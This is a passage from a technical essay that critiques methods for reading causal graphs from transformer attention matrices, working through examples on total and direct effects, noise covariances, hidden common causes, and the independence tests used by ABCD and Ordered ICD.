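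Evidence from a different kind of transformer favours direct effects. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examines a tabular foundation model, which predicts one column of a table from the others. The paper compares how much attention the target's token gives to the target's direct parents, its more distant ancestors and unrelated variables. In the first layer, all three groups receive similar average attention, between 0.050 and 0.055. In later layers, attention is concentrated on the direct parents, and among 460 pairs of parent and target, it increases with the strength of the direct effect but does not indicate its sign. The correlation between attention and total effects is negative in every layer. The paper attributes this to variables with large total effects tending to be remote ancestors, which get little attention in the late layers.

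Dividing by the diagonal wouldn't make the total-effect reading fit that model, because it multiplies every weight in the target's row by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The result doesn't automatically transfer to GPT, which reads words in order and predicts the next one. But favoring direct causes should still help prediction, because remote causes usually add no information once the direct ones are given. Total-effect weights would require the head to spread attention over remote causes in proportion to their mediated influence, and it isn't clear why training for prediction should produce that.

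### When a token gives itself little weight

The total effect of an earlier token on a position is the attention the position puts on that token divided by the attention it puts on itself, so it can be very large when the position puts little attention on itself. If a position puts 0.9 of its attention on token 1 and 0.01 on itself, the total effect of token 1 on it is 90. Such rows are common because the first token of a text often acts as an attention sink, drawing heavy weight regardless of its content. *C²DLM* (2025) accepts the link that the Intel researchers draw between attention and causal graphs, and counts sinks as outliers that make attention harder to interpret.

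The total effect of 90 is large mostly because of the choice of units. The output embedding moves by 0.9 for each unit of change in the first value vector. The row version then divides by 0.01, the position's attention weight on itself, so it measures the effect relative to the position's own contribution. Under the 2023 column version, the total effect would be 0.9, because the first token's weight on itself is always 1. A large coefficient therefore means little by itself, and coefficients aren't comparable between positions whose diagonal weights differ.

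Direct effects have a worse problem because they are differences between these large numbers. Suppose token 3 attends to tokens 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so that L(3, 1) = 90 and L(3, 2) = 9. If token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.90 and to itself with weight 0.10, then L(2, 1) = 9 and the direct effect of token 1 on token 3 is 90 - 81 = 9. If those two weights are instead 0.91 and 0.09, L(2, 1) rises to about 10.1 and the direct effect becomes 90 - 91 = -1. Shifting 0.01 of token 2's attention therefore reverses the sign of token 1's direct effect on token 3. In the column version's units, the effect changes only from 0.09 to -0.01, but the sign still flips.

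### Fixed coefficients and changing weights

An SCM's coefficients stay the same when someone intervenes, so we can use a single coefficient to predict what an intervention would do. For example, a garden sprinkler wets the ground at the same rate per minute whether a controller or a person turns it on.

Attention weights don't have this property, because the head computes them from the tokens. Replacing a token changes its key as well as its value vector, and the new key changes the token's score at every later position. Softmax then adjusts the other weights in each of those rows so that the row still sums to 1.

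Suppose that, in one dimension, tokens 1 and 2 have values of 4 and 0 and equal attention scores at position 2. The weights at position 2 are then both 0.5, so its output is 2. If a word with a value of 5 replaced token 1, the output would rise to 2.5 with the old weights. But if the new word's score is 1.1 lower, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the output falls to 1.25. The total effect L(2, 1) also drops from 1 to 1/3, and the original coefficient gives both the wrong direction and the wrong size for the change in output.

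Restricting attention to small changes doesn't remove the problem. If the vector entering the layer at position j changes slightly, the output z_i at a later position i changes by approximately

A(i, j) × (change in v_j) + A(i, j) × (v_j - z_i) × (change in s(i, j)).

The total-effect reading keeps the first term and drops the second, which is negligible only if the score hardly changes or v_j is close to the output. Replacing a word in the actual text would also change the vectors that later positions bring into the last layer, because the earlier layers would pass on the change.

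Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues say that the nonlinear parts of GPT don't affect relations between tokens. This is true of the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, but not of the softmax inside attention, which is nonlinear and acts on scores computed from pairs of tokens.

A better defence is that the paper assumes a separate SCM for each text. The coefficients then have to be constant only within one text, and a changed text gets a new SCM. This is consistent, but the SCM for "the street is wet" could no longer predict what would have followed if the fourth word had been "dry", because "the street is dry" has its own coefficients. Answering such questions is the main reason to want a causal model instead of a table of correlations.

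Freezing the attention weights is a common simplification elsewhere in interpretability research. In work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers build attribution graphs in which all interactions are linear by treating the attention pattern as a constant. They list the omission of attention computations as a problem with the method. Such a graph explains how information moved given the attention pattern, but not why the model produced that pattern.

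How much the simplification distorts depends on how much the weights vary with the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues replaced the attention matrices of several pretrained transformers with constant ones, each an average over many inputs, and tested the models on six tasks. They concluded that input-dependent attention matters less than researchers typically think. This seems to support the linearity premise, but a constant matrix would also give every text the same causal graph, and the proposal is interesting only because its graph is specific to one text. The weights therefore need to vary enough between texts to carry information about each one, yet stay the same when someone changes a word within a text.

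Even with the weights frozen, the layer and the SCM respond differently to an intervention on the variables themselves. Raising the first value vector by one unit changes the output at position 3 by A(3, 1), as the reading requires. But the variables are supposed to be the output embeddings, and the layer computes each of these from V, never from another row of Z. If an experimenter overwrites the output at position 1 while the model reads a fixed text, the output at position 3 doesn't change at all, whereas the SCM predicts a change of L(3, 1) in rescaled units. (When a model writes its own text, an output can influence later positions through the token it produces. That route goes back through the entire network, and G doesn't measure it.)

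The layer's own causal graph therefore has arrows from each value vector to the outputs at the same and later positions, and no arrows between outputs. It implies the same covariances as the SCM. In the three-token example with L(3, 1) = 0.3, all of token 1's influence on token 3 in the SCM passes through token 2. In the layer, the first value vector contributes directly to the third output with a weight of 0.158, and the second output is not used. The last layer does not perform the mediation shown in the SCM, so if the influence really is mediated, that must happen in the process that produced the text.

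### Token order as causal order

In "the street is wet because it rained", the rain made the street wet, but "rained" comes after "wet". The causal mask sets the attention weight from "wet" to "rained" to zero in every head, so the graph can have an arrow from "wet" to "rained" but not from "rained" to "wet". Rewording the sentence as "it rained, so the street is wet" reverses the possible arrow, even though the rain is the cause in both sentences.

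Without the premise that tokens come in causal order, the step from equal covariances to L = (I - G)^-1 fails. Uhler and colleagues point out that a known order turns the search for a graph into a simple estimation problem, in which an investigator only has to check whether each edge weight is zero and the difficulties about faithfulness don't come up. Rohekar and colleagues didn't have this advantage in 2023, because they explicitly avoided assuming that the symbols in a sequence came in causal order.

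A model with the wrong causal order can still fit the data perfectly. Suppose that rain raises wetness by 0.8 points per millimetre and that both noise terms have a variance of 1. A model with the arrow reversed, in which wetness raises rain by 0.49 millimetres per point, reproduces the same covariances. But it needs noise variances of 1.64 for wetness and 0.61 for rain, so assuming equal variances rules it out. Peters and Bühlmann prove that when a linear Gaussian SCM has equal noise variances, the data determine the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow. They also simulated a three-variable model in which the direct and indirect effects of the first variable on the third cancel. Two standard methods returned the wrong graph in all 100 runs, while the method that used equal variances was right every time.

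This could be used to check the order in ordinary data, but not in an attention matrix, because the theory assumes equal variances and the mask supplies the order. The covariance matrix LL^T would give the order of the text even for a sentence written backwards.

A defender of the reading can reply that the graph concerns how the text was produced, not the events it describes. The writer chose "rained" after writing "wet", and would probably have continued "the street is icy because it" differently. On this view, an arrow from "wet" to "rained" is correct. The reply fits how Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues describe their nodes, as tokens in a sequence that some process generated, and it seems to be the only way to keep the premise.

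However, the graph describes how a sentence was generated, not how the streets and rain it mentions affect each other. Applied to medical notes, the method would draw arrows from symptoms to diseases whenever a doctor mentioned the symptom first, even though the disease causes the symptom. Researchers who want a causal graph of the events need another source. *CAT* (2025) uses causal graphs over tokens to train a model's attention, but takes the causal knowledge from outside the attention weights, with the help of handwritten examples that follow human causal reasoning. The paper notes that simple matching rules have trouble finding causal relations in natural text.

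This limitation does not show up in board games. In a transcript of an Othello game, each token is a move, and the tokens appear in the order the moves were played. The graph of the text and the graph of the events have the same nodes, and no arrow can point backwards in either. Success on games would therefore be weak evidence that the method works on prose, where the two graphs differ whenever a sentence gives an effect before its cause.

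Even as a claim about how text is produced, the premise fits some texts better than others. A language model emits its tokens in order and can't revise them. People edit, so a word near the end of a paragraph may be the reason an earlier one changed. People also plan what they write. Someone who looks out of the window and decides to explain the wet street has both "wet" and "rained" in mind before writing either, so neither word causes the other. The decision, which isn't a token in the text, causes both.

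## Noise terms and hidden common causes

The total-effect reading treats the value vectors as noise terms with covariance C_U = I, meaning that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The graph search also depends on this assumption, because it tests for independence using LL^T, which is the covariance matrix of the rescaled outputs only if C_U = I.

### Where the identity matrix comes from

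Rohekar and colleagues start from a formula that doesn't need the premise. If the value vectors have covariance C_V, the output embeddings have covariance A C_V A^T. They then replace C_V with I, arguing that the columns of V are projections of the embeddings onto independent columns of W_V and citing the central limit theorem. Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues also assume C_U = I "from the central limit theorem", without further argument.

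Each column of V counts as one draw of the noise terms, so a head with 64 columns gives 64 samples. Samples normally come from separate occasions, such as many days of records showing how rain and sprinkling vary together. The 64 columns are more like 64 instruments read on a single day. A correlation across columns therefore measures how similar two embeddings are. "Cat" and "dog" may well have similar embeddings even if two people picked the words independently.

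Suppose that columns do count as samples, and that the learned columns of W_V behave like independent random draws. Let w be one such column, with mean zero and covariance S. The matching column of V is Yw, and its covariance is

Cov(Yw) = Y E[ww^T] Y^T = Y S Y^T.

Entry (i, j) of this matrix is y_i S y_j^T, where y_i is the embedding of token i as it enters the layer. The matrix is the identity only if the embeddings are orthonormal under S, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to every other. If S is a multiple of the identity, the correlation between the values of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

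The central limit theorem doesn't provide the independence between rows of V that the premise requires. Each entry of V is a sum with one term per coordinate of the embedding, so with many comparable terms it is roughly Gaussian. But the theorem only concerns the shape of the distribution, and two sums that use the same w stay exactly as correlated as they were. Although the argument does establish independence between the columns of V, having more columns doesn't help, because the estimated covariance then gets closer to Y S Y^T.

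### How similar the embeddings are

Embeddings that reach the last layer are unlikely to be at right angles, partly because earlier layers have mixed them. If two embeddings start out orthonormal and an earlier layer adds half of the first to the second, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.45. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT and found that a token's contribution to its own embedding shrinks from layer to layer, although it usually remains the largest single contribution.

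Embeddings in trained models also tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy). *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of embeddings in 21 GPT-style models. The average exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in some. In four of the five model families it fell sharply in the final two layers, so the middle-layer figures probably overstate the problem for a graph taken from the last layer.

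The similarity doesn't fall in every model, though. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that it rises again towards the last layers in most of its Llama variants. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the lowest average cosine in any layer is still 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

These measurements are of embeddings, but the premise is about value vectors, and a head could in principle learn a W_V that removes the shared direction. There is some sign of this in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026). In LLaMA3-8B, adding a head's transformed values to the embeddings, before any attention, lowered the average similarity between tokens. Attention then raised it to slightly above its starting value. The correlation between value vectors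 therefore has to be measured separately for each head.

It matters most for a head in which every position attends only to itself. L is then the identity, so the tests find no association between any two tokens. But the head's outputs are its value vectors, so if these have a correlation of 0.8, the outputs do too. Some heads are close to this pattern. Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of heads in GPT2-medium and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

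Correlated values can also create false arrows. In the earlier three-token example with L(2, 1) = 0.5, L(3, 2) = 0.6 and L(3, 1) = 0.3, token 1 has no direct effect on token 3. If the values are independent, outputs 1 and 3 are independent given output 2. If the values instead have equal variance and pairwise correlations of 0.5, outputs 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.13 when output 2 is held fixed.

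The assumption of equal variance also causes errors, which are worst at attention sinks. The variance of a token's values is roughly the squared length of its value vector divided by the number of columns. In part of their analysis, Súkeník and colleagues assume that the first token's value vector contributes nothing to the output, and they cite earlier measurements in support. Suppose positions 2 and 3 each put 0.9 of their attention on this first token, 0.1 on themselves and practically nothing on each other. AA^T gives their outputs a correlation of 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.99. If the first value vector is zero and the other two are uncorrelated, the actual correlation is 0. The tests would therefore find a near-perfect association caused entirely by a token that adds nothing to either output.

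### Texts longer than the head is wide

Let d_V be the width of a head, the number of entries in a value vector. The covariance estimated from the columns of V, VV^T / d_V, has rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix) at most d_V, or d_V - 1 if each token's average is subtracted first. The identity matrix for n tokens has rank n, so the estimate cannot equal the identity when n > d_V, whatever the embeddings are.

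Othello falls just inside this limit. The Othello model in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) has 512-dimensional embeddings and eight heads per layer, so each head is 64 wide, and a game has at most 60 moves. The movie reviews in the 2023 experiments had at most 60 tokens, also below BERT-Base's head width of 64. Even here the estimate is rough, because with 64 columns two independent tokens would typically show a chance correlation of about 0.12, positive or negative.

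Current language models are far outside the limit. Llama 3.1-8B has heads 128 wide and accepts about 128,000 tokens, so for a full-length text the estimated covariance has at most a thousandth of the rank it would need. Assuming an unlimited number of hypothetical columns does not solve the problem. The rank of Y S Y^T is still no higher than the embedding width, which is 4,096 in that model, because a 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal vectors.

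A masked attention matrix A always has an inverse, so AA^T has rank n for a text of any length, even when the outputs it is supposed to describe vary in only 128 directions.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, given the value vectors. When there are more value vectors (n) than dimensions (d_V), some are linear combinations of others, so one can change the weights without changing the output. The new weights must also add up to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom and leaves at least n - d_V - 1 independent changes. The weights can't be negative either, but softmax makes them all positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive.

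A head of width 1 is enough to show what this does to the graph. Let three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, and let token 2 divide its attention equally between itself and token 1, so that L(2, 1) = 1. Two possible rows for token 3 are:

| weights of token 3 on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | output | direct effect of token 1 on token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2 | -2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The direct effect changes sign between the two cases, even though the rest of the model receives the same number and makes the same prediction in both. A graph built from the particular weights the model computed therefore depends on differences that don't affect the model's predictions.

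The causal mask partly limits this problem. Position i can use only i value vectors, so its weights are normally unique up to position d_V + 1. All positions in an Othello game are within that range.

Brunner and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of each row that affects the output, which they call effective attention. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between raw and effective attention in BERT fell as the passages grew longer. A well-known peak of attention on BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a segment, disappeared in effective attention. But effective attention can be negative, and its rows need not sum to 1.

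Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that alternative weights count only if the head's queries and keys could produce them. With keys 64 wide, the matrix of scores has rank at most 64. For movie reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternatives per review that satisfied Brunner's conditions, and all of them needed scores of higher rank than the head could produce. Attention is therefore more identifiable than it had seemed, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. The alternatives they tested were random combinations, so the experiment provides little evidence about alternatives chosen to respect the rank limit.

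*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) later proposed efficient attention, which keeps only the part of each row that affects the output or the row's total. The paper offers a proof that these weights are never negative, but the proof must be wrong. With values 1, 2 and 3 again, the weights 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.76, 0.33 and -0.09. The row still sums to 1 and gives the same output, but the position's weight on itself is now negative. The total-effect reading divides by that weight, so both total effects would become negative.

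### Using the measured covariance

The simplest repair is to go back to A C_V A^T and estimate C_V from the model instead of assuming it. With C_V = VV^T / d_V, the formula reduces to

A C_V A^T = (AV)(AV)^T / d_V = ZZ^T / d_V,

which is the covariance of the output embeddings, apart from the subtraction of averages. This deals with sinks, because a short value vector now counts for little. It also removes the ambiguity in the weights, since any two attention matrices with the same output give the same covariance.

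*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) examines almost the same quantity, the similarity between every pair of output vectors within a single head. High similarity was more common within sentences than across them, and heads differed in how strongly they picked out repeated tokens. The second finding illustrates a weakness of the repair, because two copies of a word resemble each other whether or not the writer's first use of the word led to the second.

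If all the value vectors share a direction, every pair of tokens becomes dependent, and holding a few other tokens fixed doesn't remove the dependence. A search based on the measured covariance could then delete hardly any edges. One can subtract an average vector first, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* does before comparing embeddings. It is better to average over many texts, because subtracting a single text's average forces its vectors to sum to zero, which creates slight negative correlations.

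The repair also leaves the rank limit in place. Once a test conditions on d_V tokens, the outputs generally have no variation left, so in long texts only tests with small conditioning sets are possible.

Most importantly for the theory, L no longer gives the total effects. Suppose that C_V has an inverse. It can then be written as KΔK^T, where K is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and Δ is diagonal. The covariance of the rescaled outputs becomes

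L C_V L^T = (LK) Δ (LK)^T.

The earlier argument that equal covariances imply equal triangular matrices now identifies LK, with Δ as the noise variances. K contains the dependence between the values that comes from earlier layers. For a head in which each token attends only to itself, with two values of equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, L(2, 1) is 0 but the total effect given by LK would be 0.8.

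### Hidden common causes

Dependence between noise terms can come from the process that produced the text as well as from inside the model. For example, a writer's decision to explain a wet street can lead to both "wet" and "rained". A player's plan can likewise influence several moves in a game between people. The random Othello games have no such cause, because each move depends only on the earlier moves and chance.

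The two papers disagree about how hidden common causes affect the matrix (I - G)^-1. Rohekar and colleagues say spurious associations may make it non-triangular, while Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues say it stays triangular and only loses the rows and columns of the hidden variables.

The algebra is short if the hidden causes have no causes of their own. Let H be the hidden causes, and let B(i, h) be the direct effect of hidden cause h on token i. G covers only the observed tokens. All entries of H and U are independent with variance 1. Then

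X = GX + BH + U, and so X = (I - G)^-1 (BH + U).

Writing ^-T for the transpose of the inverse, the covariance of the observed tokens is

C_X = (I - G)^-1 (BB^T + I) (I - G)^-T.

With the hidden causes listed first, and a semicolon again separating the rows of blocks, the total effects in the whole system are

[I, 0; (I - G)^-1 B, (I - G)^-1].

Deleting the hidden rows and columns leaves (I - G)^-1, which is triangular. The 2025 paper is therefore right about total effects, since a hidden cause of two tokens doesn't make the later one affect the earlier one. The 2023 remark helps accommodate BERT, whose attention matrix has no mask, but it confuses total effects with associations.

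The deletion also discards the block (I - G)^-1 B, however, and the covariance needs that block. If L = (I - G)^-1, then

LL^T = (I - G)^-1 (I - G)^-T.

This is C_X without the BB^T term. The missing part, LBB^T L^T, is zero only if B is zero. The 2025 paper equates LL^T with the covariance and L with the total effects left after the deletion. These two claims contradict each other when there are hidden common causes.

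Two tokens with one hidden cause and no effect on each other make the conflict concrete:

X_1 = H + U_1

X_2 = H + U_2

Both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1. Regressing the second token on the first gives a weight of 1/2 = 0.5, while the total effect is 0. Setting L(2, 1) = 0 gets the total effect right but implies that the tokens are uncorrelated, when their correlation is 0.5. A head can reproduce that correlation by giving token 2 weights of 0.37 on token 1 and 0.63 on itself. L(2, 1) is then 0.58, which the theory would report as a total effect. (It is 0.58 and not 0.5 because LL^T assumes equal noise variances.)

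The same conflict arises with an ordinary attention pattern, in which each position divides its attention equally between itself and the token before it. For three tokens,

L = [1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0; 0, 1, 1] and LL^T = [1, 1, 0; 1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 2].

The zeros below the diagonal stand for weights too small for a test to detect. The total-effect reading gives token 2 a total effect of 1 on token 3. But under the covariance matrix, tokens 1 and 3 are independent, and they become dependent conditional on token 2. Under faithfulness, this means that token 2 is a collider, so it cannot be a cause of token 3. Token 3 cannot be a cause of token 2 either, because it comes later. The association between tokens 2 and 3 must therefore come from a hidden common cause, which the search algorithm can mark in its partial ancestral graph, and the total effect of token 2 on token 3 is 0. For that effect to be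 1, token 1 would need a direct effect of -1 on token 3 that exactly cancels its effect through token 2, and faithfulness rules out such cancellations.

If the value vectors carry the hidden causes, so that C_V = BB^T + I, then L C_V L^T is exactly the observed covariance and L can still be the matrix of total effects, but the covariance no longer determines L. In the two-token example, L = I with C_V = [2, 1; 1, 2] gives the same covariance as L(2, 1) = 0.5 with independent values of variance 2 and 1.5. Which of these a model ends up with depends on whether an earlier layer or the last one moved the information between the two positions, which is unrelated to whether the first token affected the second.

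Only the claim about covariance can still hold when there are hidden common causes, provided that C_V is measured and that similarity between embeddings is an acceptable stand-in for dependence between tokens. This claim also fits the training objective, since a weight of 0.5 on the first token gives the best linear prediction of the second regardless of why they are associated. However, I - L^-1 then no longer gives the sizes or signs of direct effects, and the arrows have to come from independence tests alone.

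## From the attention matrix to a sparse causal graph

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the total-effect reading gives every token an effect on every later one. A text of 20 tokens has 190 such effects. Converting them to direct effects still leaves an arrow between nearly every pair of tokens, because a direct effect is zero only when two score margins match exactly. The resulting graph would imply no independencies. To get a sparser graph, Rohekar and colleagues calculate the correlations that the attention matrix implies, then delete the edge between any two tokens that are independent according to a statistical test.

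### From covariances to p-values

The three-token text from earlier, with L(2, 1) = 0.5, L(3, 2) = 0.6 and L(3, 1) = 0.4, is small enough to work through by hand. Token 1 has a direct effect of 0.1 on token 3. The first step is to calculate the covariance matrix:

LL^T = [1, 0.5, 0.4; 0.5, 1.25, 0.8; 0.4, 0.8, 1.52].

Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of its two tokens gives correlations of 0.45 for tokens 1 and 2, 0.58 for tokens 2 and 3, and 0.32 for tokens 1 and 3.

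The next step is to find partial correlations. A partial correlation is what remains of the correlation between two variables after subtracting from each the part that others predict linearly. With r for correlation, the formula for tokens 1 and 3 with token 2 held fixed is

(r13 - r12 × r23) / sqrt((1 - r12^2)(1 - r23^2)) = 0.089.

For larger sets of fixed tokens, software such as causaldag can compute the partial correlations by inverting the correlation matrix. Hochsprung, Wahl and colleagues note that when variables are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. Otherwise, a zero partial correlation only rules out a linear association.

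The Fisher z-test then decides whether a partial correlation r is far enough from zero to count. It has three inputs: r, the sample size N, and the number of fixed variables |S|. The test statistic is

W = sqrt(N - |S| - 3) × 0.5 × ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)).

If the true partial correlation is zero, W approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and the p-value is the probability of a value at least as far from zero as the observed W, in either direction. The conditions for this are roughly normal variables, linear relations and a large enough sample, according to the *Fisher Z Test* page in the manual for Tetrad, a causal-discovery program.

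Rohekar and colleagues use a significance level of 0.01 for GPT, so they delete an edge if any test gives a p-value of 0.01 or more. With N = 64, the partial correlation of 0.089 gives W = 0.69 and p = 0.49, so the algorithm deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3. The other two edges stay, leaving a chain from token 1 through token 2 to token 3. But token 1 had a direct effect of 0.1 on token 3, which the test failed to detect, and the algorithm treats that failure as evidence that there is no effect.

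### Orienting the edges

The tests produce a set of undirected edges and, for each deleted edge, a record of which tokens were fixed when the pair came out independent (the separating set). The algorithm uses these records to work out directions. Its output is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of an edge has one of three marks. An arrowhead at a token means that this token is not a cause of the other one, a tail means that it is, and a circle means that the tests cannot tell. The most common edges are:

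| edge | meaning |
|---|---|
| j → i | j is a cause of i |
| j ↔ i | neither causes the other, so they share a hidden cause |
| j o→ i | i does not cause j, but j may cause i, or they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| j o–o i | the tests settle neither end |

The four-move Othello graph, with arrows from 0 to 2, from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 3, shows how orientation works. An attention matrix that leads to those three edges is:

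| | move 0 | move 1 | move 2 | move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **move 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **move 1** | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| **move 2** | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 |
| **move 3** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

(Before rounding, the rescaled entries below the diagonal are 1 where the graph has an arrow and 0.1 where it doesn't.)

With N = 64 and nothing held fixed, moves 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.10, which is too small to keep the edge between them. The edge between moves 1 and 2 is also removed at this stage. Moves 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.49, but it falls to 0.14 when move 0 is held fixed, so their edge is removed as well. The remaining edges are 0–2, 0–3 and 1–3.

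Moves 0 and 1 came out independent with nothing fixed, even though both have an edge to move 3. If move 3 were the middle of a chain or a fork, the path through it would be open and the two moves would be dependent. Move 3 must therefore be a collider, and both its edges get an arrowhead there. Move 0 can't be a collider between moves 2 and 3, because fixing a collider would have opened the path between them instead of blocking it. The resulting PAG is

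2 o–o 0 o→ 3 ←o 1.

The token order adds an arrowhead at move 2, since a later move can't cause an earlier one. But the other ends of all three edges are still circles. Move 1 may have caused move 3, or a hidden cause may have influenced both. The tests show that move 0 caused at least one of moves 2 and 3, but not which one.

Token order helps more in the three-token chain. The tests alone give 1 o–o 2 o–o 3. Adding an arrowhead at token 2 on its edge with token 1 also orients the edge between tokens 2 and 3, because token 2 isn't a collider and so must have a tail on that edge. The result is 1 o→ 2 → 3, so token 2 is definitely a cause of token 3. The published pseudocode for GPT starts each new edge with circles at both ends and then applies general orientation rules, with no separate step that adds arrowheads from the token order.

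### What the Markov property and faithfulness do

The causal Markov property justifies keeping an edge that survives every independence test. If neither of two tokens had a direct effect on the other and no hidden cause linked them, some set of other tokens would block every path between them, and by the Markov property they would be independent given that set. So if they stay dependent whichever tokens the algorithm conditions on, the graph must have an edge between them.

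Deleting an edge relies on the faithfulness assumption, which rules out independences caused by cancelling effects. The collider rule also relies on it, because the rule takes an independence to mean that a path is blocked.

The algorithm can also delete a real edge when effects only nearly cancel. Suppose position 2 divides its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2, while position 3 puts weights of 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48 on tokens 1, 2 and 3. After rescaling, L(2, 1) = 1, L(3, 1) = 0.1 and L(3, 2) = 1. Token 1 then has a direct effect of 0.1 - 1 = -0.9 on token 3, which is nearly canceled by an indirect effect of 1 through token 2. The correlation between tokens 1 and 3 is only 0.07, so with N = 64 the algorithm deletes their edge at once. Conditioning on token 2 would have given a partial correlation of -0.54, with a p-value far below 0.01, but the algorithm doesn't run that test after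 it has deleted the edge.

The mistake then makes the algorithm misorient a correct edge, the one between tokens 2 and 3. Since tokens 1 and 3 came out independent without conditioning on any other token, the algorithm makes token 2 a collider, which puts an arrowhead at token 2 on that edge. The PAG now rules out token 2 as a cause of token 3, although G gives token 2 a direct effect of 1 on token 3. The attention pattern is ordinary, with each position attending mostly to itself and the token before it.

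Rohekar and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that constraint-based algorithms can turn one wrong test result into several wrong edges. They expected the problem to shrink as transformers became more accurate, and argued that a perfectly accurate model would give a perfect graph if the Markov property and faithfulness held. But in this example, better prediction would help only if it changed the attention pattern.

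### ABCD and Ordered ICD

Attention-Based Causal Discovery (ABCD), the 2023 method for models such as BERT, takes AA^T as the covariance matrix, converts it to correlations and passes the partial-correlation test to a search algorithm. All the numbers come from a single pass of one text through the model, so ABCD needs no training examples of its own.

Rohekar and colleagues used Iterative Causal Discovery (ICD), which starts with an edge between every pair of tokens and a circle mark at both ends of each edge. It tests each pair for independence with no other tokens fixed, then with one fixed, then two, and so on. A rule called ICD-Sep limits which sets of fixed tokens it has to try. When a test finds independence, the algorithm deletes the edge and records the separating set. After each round it orients the edges it can, and it stops when no remaining edge has a set of the current size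 left to test.

Because ABCD doesn't assume that words come in causal order, a separating set for two words can include words from anywhere in the text, and an arrow can point from a later word to an earlier one.

For GPT, Rohekar and colleagues use the order to shorten the search. Intel Labs calls this version Ordered ICD in Causality Lab, its public code repository. It builds the graph one token at a time:

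1. Start with the first token alone.
2. Add the next token and connect it to every earlier one.
3. Test only these new edges, with larger and larger sets of earlier tokens fixed, and delete those that fail.
4. Orient the graph, then return to step 2 until the text ends.

Causes come earlier in the order, so when the algorithm tests a pair of tokens, it can ignore any token that comes after both. If the two have no edge in the true graph, some set of their direct and indirect causes separates them, and all of those causes precede the later of the two. Each possible test combines a pair with a set of tokens to fix, and for 20 tokens this restriction reduces the number of possible tests from about 50 million to 9.4 million. A real run does far fewer in either case, because it stops testing a pair at the first separating set.

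Ordered ICD also meets the requirement that a new token not change the relations among earlier tokens, because each step treats the existing edges as final. The drawback is that it never restores an edge it wrongly deleted. The algorithm runs separately for each head in the last layer, so a layer with eight heads produces eight PAGs.

### Correlations as overlaps in attention

The correlation of tokens i and j is

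(row i · row j) / (length of row i × length of row j),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two rows. Dividing a row of A by its diagonal entry changes the row's length but not this angle, which is why A and L give the same graph. In the three-token text, the first two rows of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0.33, 0.67, 0), with a cosine of 0.45, exactly as before. The p-values are the same too, so the division makes no difference to the confidence score that the 2025 paper builds from them.

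The cosine also makes it easier to see that two tokens count as associated in these tests if their positions attend to the same places, regardless of what the value vectors contain.

Since every position gives some weight to the first token, all rows overlap. For j before i, the covariance is

L(i, 1) L(j, 1) + L(i, 2) L(j, 2) + ... + L(i, j) L(j, j),

and every term is positive. No two tokens in a text can therefore be exactly independent with nothing fixed, whatever the text says.

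Fixing the first token removes the first term from this sum for all later pairs. In the earlier example of an attention sink, where positions 2 and 3 attend almost only to token 1 and themselves, this lowers their correlation from 0.99 to zero. If every position in a text behaved this way, the graph would be a star, with token 1 connected to every other token and no other edges. It would be sparse, but it would mainly reflect the sink.

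In most heads, positions also put weight on tokens other than the first and themselves. Fixing the first m tokens removes the first m terms, but the rest are still positive, so any two later tokens remain positively dependent. Exact independence requires fixing a different set, such as token 2 for tokens 1 and 3, and also requires the score margins to match.

This is a problem for colliders. Two independent causes of a third token, like moves 0 and 1 in the Othello graph, should have zero correlation. An attention matrix can't produce that, so the test removes the edge between them only if their correlation falls below its threshold. With N = 64, the test finds moves 0 and 1 independent whenever position 1 puts less than about a quarter of its attention on move 0. Both the claim that the moves are independent and the resulting arrowheads at move 3 depend on that threshold.

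### What the tests add when the order is known

If the token order is the causal order and there are no hidden common causes, the direct effects follow from the attention matrix as G = I - L^-1. Since these effects already determine the graph, the tests can only remove small ones.

One can see this from the partial correlation of tokens j and i when all other tokens before i are fixed. Let

g = G(i, j) / sqrt(1 + the sum of G(k, j)^2 over all tokens k between j and i).

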